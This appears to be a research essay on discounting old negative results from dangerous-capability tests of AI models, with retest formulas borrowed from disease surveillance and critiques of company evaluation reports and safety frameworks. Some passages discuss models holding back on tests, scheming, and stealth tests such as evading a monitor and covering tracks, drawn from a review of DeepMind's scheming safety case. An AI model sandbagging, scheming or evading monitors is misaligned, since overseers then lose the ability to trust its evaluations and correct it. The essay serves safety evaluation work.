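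The suggested remedy for both defeaters is a threshold low enough that some improvement in the real world would not make the model dangerous. The template doesn't provide the separate calculation needed to decide how much room to leave.

If a secret scaffold leaks a year after the test, a claim about what ordinary criminals can do with the model may stop being true, and the developer might not learn that the scaffold exists until the day it leaks.

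### Testers who stand in for users

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a capability test as using a substitute for real terrorists, because the developer can't test the model with them. The substitute, called a "bounding adversary", is a team at least as good as the terrorists at getting dangerous performance out of the model. If the team fails, the terrorists should fail too.

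The essay's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each member is probably more skilled than they are. The developer can support this comparison with facts about people, such as hours worked, qualifications and access to the model, without having to find the true limit of what the model can do.

The comparison holds only in what the essay calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its environment stay the same. Suppose the threshold on a dangerous task is 40%, and in January the contractors get a model to 35% when lone attackers could reach only 25%. By December, a free scaffold lets any of those attackers reach 45%. The January result is still correct, but the contractors didn't have that scaffold when they produced it.

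A red team of 100 cannot match the combined progress of everyone who works on scaffolds and training methods, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could ever assemble a team that could. It proposes dividing the changing deployment into periods and treating conditions within each as fixed. At the start of each new period, the developer repeats the tests using methods that have appeared since the last ones. The red team can read the same published research as the attackers, so it can also use the December scaffold and should regain its lead over them.

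This approximation depends on little changing within a period. It also works less well against attackers who develop their own methods, because the red team can't read about those methods. The developer must be able to act on a bad result, so Redwood Research limits the approach to models that stay on secure servers.

The testers' lead is more secure if they have access the public lacks, such as permission to fine-tune the model. Even so, in *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) expect it to be difficult to match a state's knowledge of possible attacks.

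They see no current way to show that elicitation was adequate for a model that might cause harm on its own. No group of people can serve as the comparison, so testers would have to come close to the model's true limit. A model that works differently from a human attacker may also be able to skip a proxy task that the human would have to complete. Redwood Research treats this as a separate kind of elicitation, in which testers have to rule out that the model is holding back. Hiring more contractors helps much less with this kind.

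### Hosted models and released weights

If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers and a new scaffold makes the model more dangerous than the safety case allowed, the developer can test the model again, add filters, restrict who may use it or switch it off. An inability argument for such a model can be fairly short-lived and still be useful, provided the developer notices in time that the argument has failed.

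Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't do any of these things for downloaded copies. Goemans and colleagues conclude that the safety case for such a model needs more foresight. On the day of release, the developer has to consider every method that people may invent while copies exist, including fine-tuning on data that nobody has collected yet.

Retesting a published model is still worthwhile because it can warn network defenders and show the developer that its next release needs more caution. Outside researchers also have the weights and may discover a missed capability before an attacker does. But retesting can't restore the old safety case, because the model will stay available even if it turns out to be dangerous.

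The difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights depends on security. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights gets nearly everything that publication would have given them, and the developer may not know about the theft. Every argument that relies on monitoring and withdrawal then fails for that thief, although it may still hold for ordinary users. A developer that plans to retest therefore needs to include server security among the premises of its safety case.

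Hosting also doesn't ensure that the developer will act. Withdrawing a popular model costs money and annoys customers, and the evidence against it will often be uncertain. A procedure written before release at least settles who decides and on what evidence.

### What companies have reported

Developers have often published the scores without the rest of the argument. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. His main complaint is that the companies rarely explained why their results showed that a model was safe, or what result would have changed their minds.

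OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain how it had concluded that o3 had not yet reached that point. Another OpenAI system, Deep Research, scored 70% on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises without internet access. OpenAI argued that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at these exercises, but did not say what score would be sufficient. Without a stated threshold, nobody can tell later whether a model with a better scaffold has crossed it.

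Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies elicited their models poorly. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier reached 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. If the scores are comparable, the gap between METR's and Anthropic's results for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's results for the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. That may account for the gap, but Stein-Perlman wanted the company to explain it.

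Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic later gave the model one attempt on such tasks.

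A test can also stop being useful for ruling out danger when models become too good at it. Anthropic said in its Sonnet 3.7 report that this had happened to its version of LAB-Bench, a biology test. Stein-Perlman notes that in the Claude 4 report, the company neither repeated this statement nor explained whether it still applied.

The companies gave some reasons. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. Anthropic argued that a model which fails certain hacking exercises is unlikely to help experts much, because real systems run more complex software, update quickly and resist repeated attempts to break in. Readers can dispute whether the exercises are a valid proxy for real hacking. Stein-Perlman accepts that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models lacked dangerous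 skills, though the company gave no thresholds.

He describes his examples of poor elicitation as cherry-picked, because the public information doesn't allow a systematic study. The examples show that large underestimates happened, but they can't support his conclusion that reported capabilities are generally well below the true ones. The complaint about missing explanations is stronger, because anyone can check it against the reports.

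Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require each developer to list the assumptions behind its evaluations and justify them to independent experts, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers. The proposal would make it easier to see which assumptions no longer held, but at present it would also stop much development, because Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions can't be justified yet.

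### A published case and its review

Google DeepMind has gone further than most by publishing an explicit inability argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). According to the review, the argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs as follows:

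- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to act on that knowledge.
- Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.

The argument only needs the model to lack one of the two abilities, so it could still hold if a new method supplied the other. The reviewers worry that ordinary changes to the system around the model could partly supply both. Prompts, stored memories and internal documents can give a model information about its situation, and a scaffold can link many innocent-looking steps into a harmful sequence. The tests mainly examined the model in isolation, so they could miss this even if every result was correct. If a developer later gives the same model a longer memory or more tools, that changes the system the safety case describes.

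The case also relies on human oversight. Google DeepMind assumed that people would supervise the model at least as well as companies supervise employees, and that under such supervision only someone exceptionally stealthy could do severe harm. The reviewers found no detailed evidence for this. They cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital that cost more than $460 million in 2012. Both were accidents that involved no stealth, so they count more against the case's main claim, that the model couldn't cause severe harm, than against the narrower argument about scheming.

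Oversight may also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Staff who have seen a model do good work for months tend to check it less, and models produce more code than people can carefully read. The reviewers add that if a model helps write the programs that monitor its successors, a flaw in its work could weaken the safety case for those later models.

Nine of the eleven proxy tasks for situational awareness followed one pattern, in which the model had to realise it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Most of the tests lasted a single session and couldn't detect awareness that builds up over many conversations. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitor. They judged the results "moderate confirmation" that the model lacked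 the behaviours the tests measured, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use.

Google DeepMind extended the safety case to the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers call this limit informal because it isn't tied to anything measurable and the case lists no event that would require a new assessment. Meanwhile, the company was working to improve models' planning and understanding of other minds. These abilities make products more useful but may also make a model stealthier. The reviewers recommend that a safety case list the changes that require reassessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, wider deployment or news of a new threat.

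The reviewers also praised Google DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and for listing many defeaters itself, including that later scaffolds might reveal abilities the tests had missed. The company thought the case would still hold in the near future, but the reviewers found no estimate of the remaining risk and no explanation of why it was acceptable.

The review has limits. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, had little contact with Google DeepMind, and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They couldn't tell whether the company used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research. If it was research, some of the missing documents are a less serious failing. The overlap among the tests and the lack of conditions for reassessment are weaknesses either way.

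Keeping a safety case up to date is normal practice in other fields. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that testing must continue even after a developer has presented a convincing case, and notes that the military keeps re-evaluating its hardware and software until it retires them. Safety engineers use the term "shelf-ware" for a case that someone writes to get approval and nobody opens again.

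AI developers would have to revise their safety cases more often than most others who write them, and they lack the tools to do so. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists three obstacles: too much incoming evidence, no easy way to update the argument automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and no common standards for managing either. A single new scaffold might affect the proxy tasks, the fine-tuning results and the comparison between testers and users, and someone has to work out which claims need revising as a result.

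## How to discount an old negative result

A developer who reviews a safety case a year after release has to decide how much weight to give an old negative result. The test couldn't have used methods invented since then, but the search may have been thorough, so the result shouldn't simply be thrown away. Veterinary officials have the same problem with old surveys for animal diseases, and they handle it with a simple formula.

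### A rule from veterinary medicine

A country that claims to be free of an animal disease can't examine every animal, so it relies on surveys that found no cases. A survey may have missed an infection, and the disease may have entered the country since. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) showed how to combine such evidence, including old surveys, into one probability that the country is free of the disease. According to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, this is now the reference method for complex surveillance systems.

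Let p be the probability that the disease is present even though every survey was negative, and let h be the probability that it arrives and takes hold during the next period. If nobody runs another survey, the probability at the end of the period is

p′ = p + (1 − p)h.

The first term covers an infection that was present all along, and the second covers one that later entered a disease-free country.

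*Combining information from surveys of several species to estimate the probability* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) applies the rule to the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can cause a deadly disease in people. Nobody had ever found it in Sweden, Finland or mainland Norway. All three required owners to treat dogs and cats for worms before bringing them in, and the countries had to justify this requirement by showing that they were free of the parasite.

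In Sweden, the most likely source was an infected dog from abroad. Wahlström and colleagues took 45% as the most likely value for the chance that at least one such dog would enter in a given year. They put the chance that it would excrete eggs at 60%, and the chance that the eggs would start a lasting cycle in wildlife at 50%. Multiplying these gives an h of 13.5% a year. If Sweden was 99% likely to be free at the end of one year, then without new tests it would be only about 86% likely to be free a year later.

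New tests can restore the lost confidence. Suppose that 1% of foxes in an infected country carry the parasite, and that the test detects four infected foxes out of five. A survey of 300 foxes in such a country has a 91% chance of detecting at least one case, so a negative result raises the probability that a country is free of the parasite from 86% to between 98% and 99%. Sweden tested at least 200 foxes a year from 2001 to 2009, along with other animals, and Wahlström and colleagues estimated a 99% probability that the country was free of the parasite at the end of that period.

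A survey that finds no infection can only rule out infection above a given level. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) calculated what five years without a detected case would show about polio in Australia. The country would be about 97% likely to have polio below one infection per 100,000 people, but only 57% likely to have it below one per million. Claims that a model lacks a capability depend on the threshold in the same way. A best score of 19% is stronger evidence that a model can't reach 40% than that it can't reach 20%.

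### The rule applied to an AI model

For an AI model, p is the probability that the claim of inability is false, and h is the chance per period that a method sufficient to show the capability becomes available to the stated group. The method may be new, or it may be an old one that the group can now afford.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the failure of a search with a 90% chance of detection has lowered p from 30% to 4.1%. If h is 5% a quarter and nobody tests the model again, p rises like this:

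| Time since the test | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| 3 months | 8.9% |
| 6 months | 13.5% |
| 9 months | 17.8% |
| 12 months | 21.9% |

After a year, the testers repeat the search with up-to-date methods and again have a 90% chance of finding a sufficient method if one exists. If they fail, p falls from about 22% to about 2.7%, which is lower than the original 4.1% because the second search started from 22% instead of 30%.

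These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured h for a dangerous capability, and the result depends heavily on it. If h were 1% a quarter, p would be about 8% after a year.

### How often to retest

Repeated negative tests raise confidence only up to a limit. Australia's polio surveillance, which looks for the virus in children with sudden paralysis, had about an 8% chance each month of detecting polio if one person in 100,000 was infected. Watkins and colleagues put the monthly chance of polio arriving at no more than about 0.3%. The probability that Australia was free of polio rose from a starting value of 50% to 97% after five years and 98% after ten. Another ten years added nothing, because by then each month's evidence only made up for the value that older evidence had lost.

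They also derived a formula for this limit. Let d be the chance that a retest finds a sufficient method if there is one, and let h now be the chance that such a method appears between one retest and the next. If every retest fails, p eventually settles at

h/d just before each retest, and h(1 − d) / (d(1 − h)) just after it.

With h again at 5% a quarter, or about 18.5% a year, the results are:

| Retests | Chance of detection, d | p just before a retest | p just after |
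|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 90% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Every quarter | 50% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| Every year | 90% | 20.6% | 2.5% |
| Every year | 50% | 37.1% | 22.8% |

A developer who wants to keep p below 10% at all times would do better with a mediocre search every quarter than an excellent one every year, provided each search has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. The quarterly searches keep p between 5% and 10%. The annual search gives a lower p on the day of the test, but p then rises to about 21% before the next one.

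Retesting can't keep the claim credible if d is smaller than h. When a yearly retest has a 15% chance of detection and methods have an 18.5% chance of appearing each year, the claim becomes less credible every year, even if the model fails every test.

### Where the comparison breaks down

New methods arrive at a varying rate, as do animal diseases. In *Quantitative assessment of the probability of introducing bovine brucellosis*, Foddai and colleagues (2020) estimated the chance that imported cattle would bring bovine brucellosis into England. Between 2013 and 2016, their main estimate varied from 1.3% to 5.5% a quarter. For 2016 it was 2.8%, with a plausible range from 0.4% to 10.7%. Under different assumptions, they expected only one introduction in about 125 years.

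If AI testers were equally unsure about h, the result would depend mostly on which value they chose. Starting from 4.1%, p would be about 6% after a year with the low value and 39% with the high one. Cattle importers at least keep records of how many animals they bring in and where from, while nobody keeps a similar record of attempts to improve scaffolds.

New methods can also overturn many claims at once. If a company has 20 inability claims, each with a 22% chance of being false, about four will be false on average. But one new scaffold could refute ten together, and in another year none might be refuted, so a company that plans for four failures a year may be unprepared for ten in a month.

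Retests can also share blind spots. Suppose one in ten sufficient methods is of a kind the testers would never think of, and they always find the rest. Their search has a 90% chance of success, as in the example above. After five years of failed annual retests, the rule gives a p of about 2.5%. The correct figure is about 13%, because methods of the overlooked kind have had five years to accumulate and no retest could have found them.

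Polio in Nigeria shows what can happen when people overestimate their ability to detect something. By early 2015, nobody had found wild poliovirus there for months. Under one model, the probability that it was gone was 84%, and if it was still circulating, the chance of detecting a case by the end of the year was more than 99%. Nobody detected a case that year, but in July 2016 the virus turned up in four patients and four healthy contacts, all in the north-eastern state of Borno.

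Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, later reanalysed the same period. They estimated the quality of surveillance month by month in each of Nigeria's 774 local government areas and found that it varied widely. Their model put the probability that Nigeria was free of the virus at 85% after 23 months without a detection. The virus's return is consistent with that figure, since something with a 15% chance happens fairly often, but it shows that 85% should give little comfort. The model put the probability at 98% for August 2020, when officials declared the virus eliminated. Nightingale and colleagues already knew both outcomes when they built their model, so its success is less impressive than a correct forecast would have been.

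A testing team's average chance of finding a method can hide the same unevenness. The team might be excellent at writing prompts, adequate at building scaffolds and hopeless at fine-tuning. If the next advance is in fine-tuning, the average is a poor guide to whether the team will find it.

Veterinarians also know more about what their tests miss. Wahlström and colleagues could draw on a study of wild foxes in which one test detected about 84% of infected animals, but only 40% of those with 20 worms or fewer. AI testers have no comparable supply of models known to have a dangerous skill that is hard to bring out, and the nearest substitute is to plant skills in a model.

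### Estimating how fast new methods arrive

Testers can estimate h from parts, as Wahlström and colleagues did for Sweden. They might put the chance that someone publishes a substantially better scaffold for this kind of task at 40% each quarter, the chance that it gets the model over the threshold at 25%, and the chance that the attackers in question can afford it at 50%. The product is 5%. The parts are still guesses, but a critic can dispute each one separately, and the testers can revise one without redoing the others.

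Sometimes there isn't enough information to estimate how fast a negative result goes out of date. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants (PPR)*, a survey of a disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, used two values for the yearly chance of the disease entering, 1% and 5%, because there was no full assessment of that risk. The disease reappeared in Georgia in March 2024, eight years after the previous outbreak. A rate of 1% a year implies only an 8% chance of an introduction within eight years, and 5% implies a 34% chance. One event can't establish the true rate, but it makes the lower value look less plausible. AI testers who have to guess should likewise report results for several rates, and revise those rates whenever an old claim that a model lacks a capability proves wrong.

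Testers could get better evidence by taking 40 harmless tasks that a model failed in a thorough test, waiting a year, and retrying them on the same weights with methods published in the meantime. If the model now solves 6 tasks, the yearly rate is 15%, or about 4% a quarter. With only 40 tasks, the 95% interval for the yearly rate runs from about 6% to 30%. The testers would need to check when each successful method first appeared, because success with a method that already existed at the time of the first test is evidence about d, not h.

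Eli Lifland and Joel Becker have argued for such experiments in a proposal written for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They started from the review by Davidson and colleagues, which expressed each technique's benefit as an equivalent increase in training compute, and tried to estimate how quickly such benefits grow. They call their estimates very rough and conclude that the existing data are insufficient. They want researchers to test dangerous capabilities directly, since average gains across ordinary benchmarks may predict them poorly.

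How well different techniques combine also matters. Two techniques that are each worth a fivefold increase in training compute might together be worth a 25-fold increase if they correct separate weaknesses. If both correct the same weakness, the second may add almost nothing. Multiplying every published gain together will therefore make a forecast too high, while counting only the best single technique may make it too low.

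Another approach is to ask a panel. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the Delphi method with language models as the experts. Each model gives a separate estimate, then revises it after seeing the others' reasoning. Other people can rerun the process and read all of the reasoning, which makes the estimate easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, since the models may share the same mistaken assumptions.

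### A forecast and its outcome

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, for both weak and strong elicitation. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. First they fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. In symbols, if x is the release date, z the rating and y the score,

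z = cx + d₀ and y = σ(ez + f),

where σ is the S-shaped function and c, d₀, e and f are constants fitted to the data.

The weak-elicitation scores came from running 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file-editing tool, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The strong-elicitation scores added the best results from public leaderboards. The forecast was that the best models would reach 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong by January 2026.

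When OpenAI published its criticism of the benchmark in early 2026, the best score was 80.9%, about six points below the forecast for strong elicitation. The method's typical error was 9.5 points when Pimpale and colleagues tested it on older data from other benchmarks, so a six-point miss is unsurprising. They had warned that the forecast might be too low because it ignored the growing use of inference compute, but it turned out too high. The benchmark's faulty tests and leaked answers also make the comparison hard to interpret. Checking the forecast for weak elicitation would require running the models of January 2026 in the same simple scaffold.

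Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not give testers a value for h, because it follows the best model at each date, and most of the predicted rise could come from new models. The difference between the two forecasts, 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, is more useful because it suggests how much elicitation can add to models of the same generation.

On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, the forecasts were 55% and 66%, 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into raising scores on Cybench. A small gap between weak and strong results may therefore show only that few people have tried to raise the scores. A developer who assumed better elicitation could add at most 11 points to a cyber score might allow too small a margin.

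Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show how large a safety margin a developer might have needed. The model scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. If the danger threshold had been 40%, the model would have been 7 points below it in the developer's test with the simple scaffold, but someone using the public scaffold could have got it 22 points above. The best scaffolds are often tailored to the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding a bug and writing a test, for example, so some of the 29-point gain might not carry over to other programming work.

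### Choosing a safety margin

A developer can act on these estimates by setting a safety margin, which means checking whether the model is far enough below the danger threshold to stay below it until the next test. METR recommends such a margin in its example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities because the developer may improve the model's performance before the next round of tests, and so may outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights.

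The margin should depend on how much scores on similar tasks have risen over the same length of time. Suppose testers spent a year trying new methods with unchanged models on 20 harmless tests. The best score rose by less than 5 points on 14 tests, by 5 to 15 points on 4, and by more than 15 points on 2. A margin of 5 points would have been too small on 6 of the 20 tests (30%), and a margin of 15 points would have been too small on 2 (10%).

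A developer who will accept a 10% chance of failure over the year should therefore stop relying on the claim that the model lacks the capability once its score is within 15 points of the threshold. Retesting every quarter would allow a smaller margin, because less can change in three months. The 10% figure is very uncertain because the record contains only two large gains.

The margin should also depend on how good the first test was. METR's further work on a well-trained GPT-4 added 8 points, which could have been chance, whereas a better scaffold added 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the testers used a crude scaffold, the margin has to cover existing methods they missed as well as future ones. Running a better test is usually easier than keeping a margin of 30 points.

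A fixed margin in points can also be misleading near the top or bottom of a scale. A model that solves none of 50 difficult tasks scores 20 points below a 20% threshold, but all the tasks may depend on the same missing step. A scaffold that supplied that step could raise the score from 0% to 60%. Records of partial progress would show whether the model keeps failing at the same point.

### From one claim to a whole safety case

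The discount rule gives a probability for one claim, but a safety case depends on many. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of Goemans and colleagues' safety case template for cyberattacks, in which seven components all have to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 95%. They got almost the same answer by adding the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%.

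An ageing test result can use up this allowance by itself. Suppose we are 99.3% confident in each of six components, and the seventh is the inability claim from the example above. On the day of the test, the claim has a 4.1% chance of being false, so confidence in the conclusion is about 92%. A year later, that confidence is about 75% if nothing else has changed.

Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies only to components that are independent and all necessary. A developer can make a stronger case by giving several different arguments for the same claim, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. For example, if a test result is getting old, a filter that blocks dangerous requests might still support the claim that the release is safe.

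A developer can also make a weaker claim with more confidence, such as that a model won't reach a threshold before 30 June. Old test results support this claim better than the same claim with no end date, and everyone knows they will need new evidence by 30 June.

Barrett and colleagues find it hard to put credible numbers on such claims, particularly those about the future, but they think trying improves a safety case. They suggest ranking doubts by how likely they are to prove justified, how much they would lower confidence in the conclusion and how much work it would take to resolve them. This ranking is also a sensible way to decide what to retest first. A developer with money for two retests should retest claims that are both doubtful and important, even if other results are older.

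### What company policies provide

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Two parts of their standard apply to old negative results. Danger thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly. Companies should also keep checking their protections after release, because better scaffolds or new kinds of attack may make stronger ones necessary "even if model capabilities remain constant". By this standard, better elicitation alone can be a reason to act.

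The published policies fall well short of the standard. The table shows the scores of three leading developers, the median for all twelve companies, and the score a company would get by adopting the best provision from any of them on every criterion.

| | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
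| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best provisions combined | 54% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Risk analysis includes setting thresholds, risk treatment includes monitoring after release, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best performance by any company is lower in risk analysis than in the other two areas, so a company that wants a good method for setting thresholds and margins can't just copy a competitor's.

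Vague wording makes it hard to tell when a company has to reconsider an old result. The SaferAI researchers scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Google DeepMind's framework relies heavily on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". An outsider can't show that a company has ignored such a trigger, because the company decides whether it applies. Meta made more detailed commitments to monitoring after release, which is one reason it scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind overall.

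Companies can also remove a threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, did not. According to the SaferAI researchers, Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. They ask companies to publish a record of changes with reasons, so that outsiders can tell a justified revision from a weakening. Such a record would also show which threshold applied when an old test was run.

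Who decides whether to retest a model matters as much as what triggers the decision. If the team that wants to keep selling a model also decides whether to retest it with a new scaffold, the team has a reason to wait. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less in practice. They don't measure whether a threshold or monitoring plan is any good, and they depend on the researchers' judgment. Policies also change. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and the company released version 3 in February 2026.

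The law has begun to give these documents more weight. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, signatories must give the EU's AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to retest every six months is easier to break than a promise to retest "as appropriate", so the law could discourage precise commitments unless it also requires them.

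A good policy would combine a time limit with specific triggers. For example, a developer could promise to retest after six months, or within two weeks if a published method raises a similar model's score by 10 points on a related test. The time limit protects against methods nobody noticed, and the trigger avoids a six-month wait after an obvious advance. The "deployment window" proposed by Clymer and colleagues would provide the time limit, and the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for specific triggers.

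### Discounting too fast or too slowly

If a developer discounts old results too slowly, it may keep relying on a claim that has become false. If it discounts them too fast, it pays for unnecessary tests and safeguards and may withhold a useful model. Disease control involves the same trade-off. Wahlström and colleagues acknowledge that worming rules require money and effort from pet owners and might seem disproportionate. Countries also want to know when they can safely stop using the oral polio vaccine. Nightingale and colleagues chose cautious assumptions because declaring polio gone too early could do great harm.

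A simple comparison of costs can suggest when to retest. Let C be the cost of a retest and L the loss that the developer could still prevent if it learned now that the claim was false. A retest is worth its cost when

p × d × L > C, or p > C / (d × L).

If a retest costs $200,000, has a 90% chance of finding a sufficient method and could prevent a $2 million loss, it is worth doing once p exceeds about 11%. In the example above, p passes 11% between three and six months after the first test. This date is only rough because the calculation leaves out the value of waiting for better methods.

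If the preventable loss is $100 million, the retest is worth its cost when p exceeds about 0.2%. In the example, p is already far above that on the day of the first test. But repeating the same search the next morning would achieve little, so the developer would do better to hire an independent team or add safeguards that work even if the model has the capability.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to apply the discount before release, over the whole time people are likely to use the model. With h at 5% a quarter, a claim that starts with a 4.1% chance of being false has a 66% chance of being false after five years. The true rate may fall as people lose interest in an old model, or rise as newer models get better at writing scaffolds for it. Still, a test result that is strong enough to justify a year of hosted access may be far too weak to justify publishing the weights.

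Some old results need hardly any discount. Almost no plausible scaffold would enable GPT-2 to plan a cyberattack by itself, and a developer that rechecked this every quarter would have less money for testing its new models. The discount should be largest for models that came close to the threshold, especially if the testers used few methods and the field has advanced quickly since.

### The minimum record

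Discounting an old result properly requires knowing what the testers did. The table lists the minimum they should record, with a hypothetical example in which a model's best score on a set of cyber tasks was 22% and the danger threshold was 40%.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights released on 3 March, with safety training removed |
| Methods | Two scaffolds, 60 prompts, a command line and web access, and fine-tuning on 2,000 solved exercises |
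| Effort | Four engineers for three weeks, two of them with security experience |
| Budget | Up to 50 million tokens a run, ten runs a task, $40,000 in total |
| Date | Tests ended on 28 March and used methods public by 1 March |
| Assumed users | Criminal groups of up to five people with $50,000 and no access to the weights |
| Retest trigger | 28 September, or any public method that adds 10 points to a similar model's score on related tasks |

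The model version lets later testers use the same weights, and the list of methods shows them what is left to try. The effort and budget help them judge how likely the search was to succeed. If someone reports a score of 45% in June, the date of the original test helps show whether the testers missed an existing method or a new one has appeared since. The description of the assumed users helps readers judge whether the June result matters, since a method that costs $500,000 would not refute a claim about groups with $50,000. It would matter if the price fell to $50,000, so the retest trigger should cover falling costs as well as new methods.

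Testers who have estimated p, d and h should add them to the record with their reasons. A later reader who disagrees with one of the numbers can then change it and repeat the calculation.
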